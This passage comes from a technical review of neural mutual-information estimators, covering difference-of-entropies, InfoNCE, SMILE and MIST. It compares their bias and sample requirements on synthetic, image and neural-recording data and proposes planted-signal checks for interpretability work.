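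McAllester and Stratos tried a more flexible approach, estimating the entropy of X with one probability model and the entropy of X given Y with another, then subtracting the second estimate from the first. They tested this approach on 128 independent Gaussian pairs. Every method trained on 3,000 fresh batches of 128 samples, or 384,000 samples in all.

| True MI (nats) | InfoNCE | Donsker–Varadhan | Difference of entropies |
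|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.72 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 10.27 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 61.96 | 104.18 |

The difference of entropies was far more accurate than the lower bounds, even when the models used the wrong distribution (logistic instead of Gaussian). However, the researchers chose each method's settings to match the true MI, which nobody can do with real data. Both entropy estimates tend to be too high, so their difference can be too high or too low.

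### Dependence through a few variables

Abdelaleem and colleagues make the strongest case for neural estimation from small samples. They argue that the number of dimensions in the data hardly matters if a few hidden variables account for all the dependence between X and Y. To test this, they generated ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with a total MI of 4 bits (2.8 nats). Two fixed random networks then turned the ten variables on each side into 500.

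After each pass through the training data, they measure MI on held-out data, and they stop training when this value peaks. They then report the MI on the training data at that point, because the held-out value tends to be too low.

The next step tests for sample-size bias by dividing the data into 2, 3, and so on up to 10 separate parts, estimating MI on each part, and plotting the average against the number of parts. If the points lie close to a straight line, extending it to zero parts gives an estimate for unlimited data, with an error bar. If no straight line fits even after dropping the smallest subsets, the estimation is reported as failed. The procedure also increases the number of dimensions inside the critic until the estimate stops rising.

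With only 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, this procedure gave an estimate close to the true 4 bits. When the true value was 8 bits (5.5 nats), InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits because the batch size was 128, and SMILE greatly overestimated the value as the sample grew. A version of SMILE that adds random noise to the critic's internal representation and penalizes that representation's complexity stayed accurate from about 100 samples upwards.

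The results depended heavily on the number of hidden variables. With 100 or 500 hidden variables and the same total of 4 bits of mutual information, the estimates stayed far too low even with about 100,000 samples. For a linear Gaussian model, the researchers derive the smallest sample size at which any dependence becomes detectable. For a total of 4 bits, their formula gives about 1 sample for 10 hidden variables, 550 for 100 and 18,000 for 500.

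These results seem to conflict with those of the planted-signal test, where a single hidden variable carried all the dependence and the critics still failed to detect most of it with 7,352 samples. One likely reason is that the two kinds of data contain different amounts of unrelated variation. In the 500-dimensional test, every coordinate is a function of the same ten variables, so the critic has nothing else to fit. The planted signal lay among thousands of directions of independent noise. The protein researchers also reported held-out scores, which Abdelaleem and colleagues would expect to be too low. Two layers of a real network could resemble either case, since they may share only a small part of each layer's variation.

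A test with images of handwritten digits contained more unrelated variation. One image in each pair was randomly rotated and resized, and the other had added noise. The two shared only the digit's identity, so the true MI was log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. About 512 pairs were enough to detect the dependence, but the procedure would underestimate the MI with fewer than about 4,000. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

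Prior training can reduce the number of samples needed. For noisy colour photographs, estimates from a critic trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 images. When the critic received its input from a fixed, pretrained image network, the estimate settled quickly at about 3 bits for ten classes. This is encouraging for interpretability, because the activations it studies already come from a trained network.

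### An estimator trained on synthetic data

*MIST* trains a network to predict MI from samples, so the estimator's assumptions come from its training examples. These were 625,000 synthetic data sets with known MI, each with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. The trained network estimates the MI of a new data set in a single pass, with no need to train a critic. The next table gives the mean squared error for 300 to 500 samples. The true MI ranged from 0 to 40.

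| Estimator | Families of distributions used in training | New families |
|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.28 | 8.8 |
| KSG | 27 | 43 |
| InfoNCE | 32 | 50 |
| MINE | 120,000 | 33,000 |

MIST was far more accurate than KSG, but the wide range of MI values explains part of the gap. KSG estimates can't exceed 5 or 6 nats at these sample sizes, so a single data set with an MI of 20 nats adds about 200 to KSG's squared error. A comparison restricted to weak dependence would be more relevant to many interpretability questions.

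The error on new families matters more to users, since real activations belong to none of the training families. A mean squared error of 8.8 corresponds to a typical error of about 3. The mean squared error was also similar across sample sizes, at 8.0 for data sets of 10 to 100 samples and 7.3 for those of 100 to 300. More samples apparently can't correct a prediction that relies on the wrong family. The new families came from the same software library as the training data, so the error on real activations could be even larger.

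MIST can't take a 4,096-unit layer directly, because it was trained on data with at most 32 dimensions. Its developers recommend projecting wider data to fewer than 32 dimensions first. Even a perfect estimate of the MI between the projections would be only a lower bound on the MI between the full layers.

### Checking for the structure

In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated the MI between 32 stimuli and recordings of up to 11,523 neurons. They assumed that the neurons fire independently for a given stimulus, an assumption whose predictions researchers can test. This let them estimate one firing probability per neuron and stimulus instead of a probability for every joint response pattern, of which there are far too many. With K stimuli, N neurons and T presentations, the bias is about K(N + 1)/(2T) nats, so it grows linearly with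 the number of neurons rather than exponentially. For 32 stimuli, 63 neurons and 10,000 presentations, it would be 0.10 nats.

The assumption also predicts how strongly the neurons should correlate across stimuli. The prediction matched recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching striped patterns, so the estimate there is credible. In a salamander retina, the measured correlations were much stronger than predicted, so the estimate describes a hypothetical population of independent neurons, and the true MI could be higher or lower.

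It is harder to verify that the dependence is low-dimensional. Abdelaleem and colleagues expect the subsampling plot to curve when there are too many hidden variables. But below the detection threshold, their estimates are close to zero at every sample size, and the plot would be a flat line. Two unrelated layers would produce the same plot, so a low, stable estimate can't distinguish independence from dependence that is too complex to detect. Abdelaleem and colleagues also warn that a straight line can be misleading if training hasn't found a good critic.

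The MIST paper proposes a different warning sign, the distance between a new data set and the training data, measured inside the network. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the loss of accuracy, so a large distance is a good reason to distrust the estimate, though the estimate can still be wrong when the distance is small.

A more direct test is to shuffle the inputs of one layer, as for a permutation null, and then add a known common signal to both layers. An estimator that finds only a quarter of the planted information at the same n and d can't support a claim that two layers have little in common. Running it without the planted signal gives its null baseline, and repeating both tests with new seeds shows the variation between runs. However, the test covers only the type of dependence planted. An estimator that recovers a linear signal along one direction could still miss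 a signal that depends on the interaction of many units.
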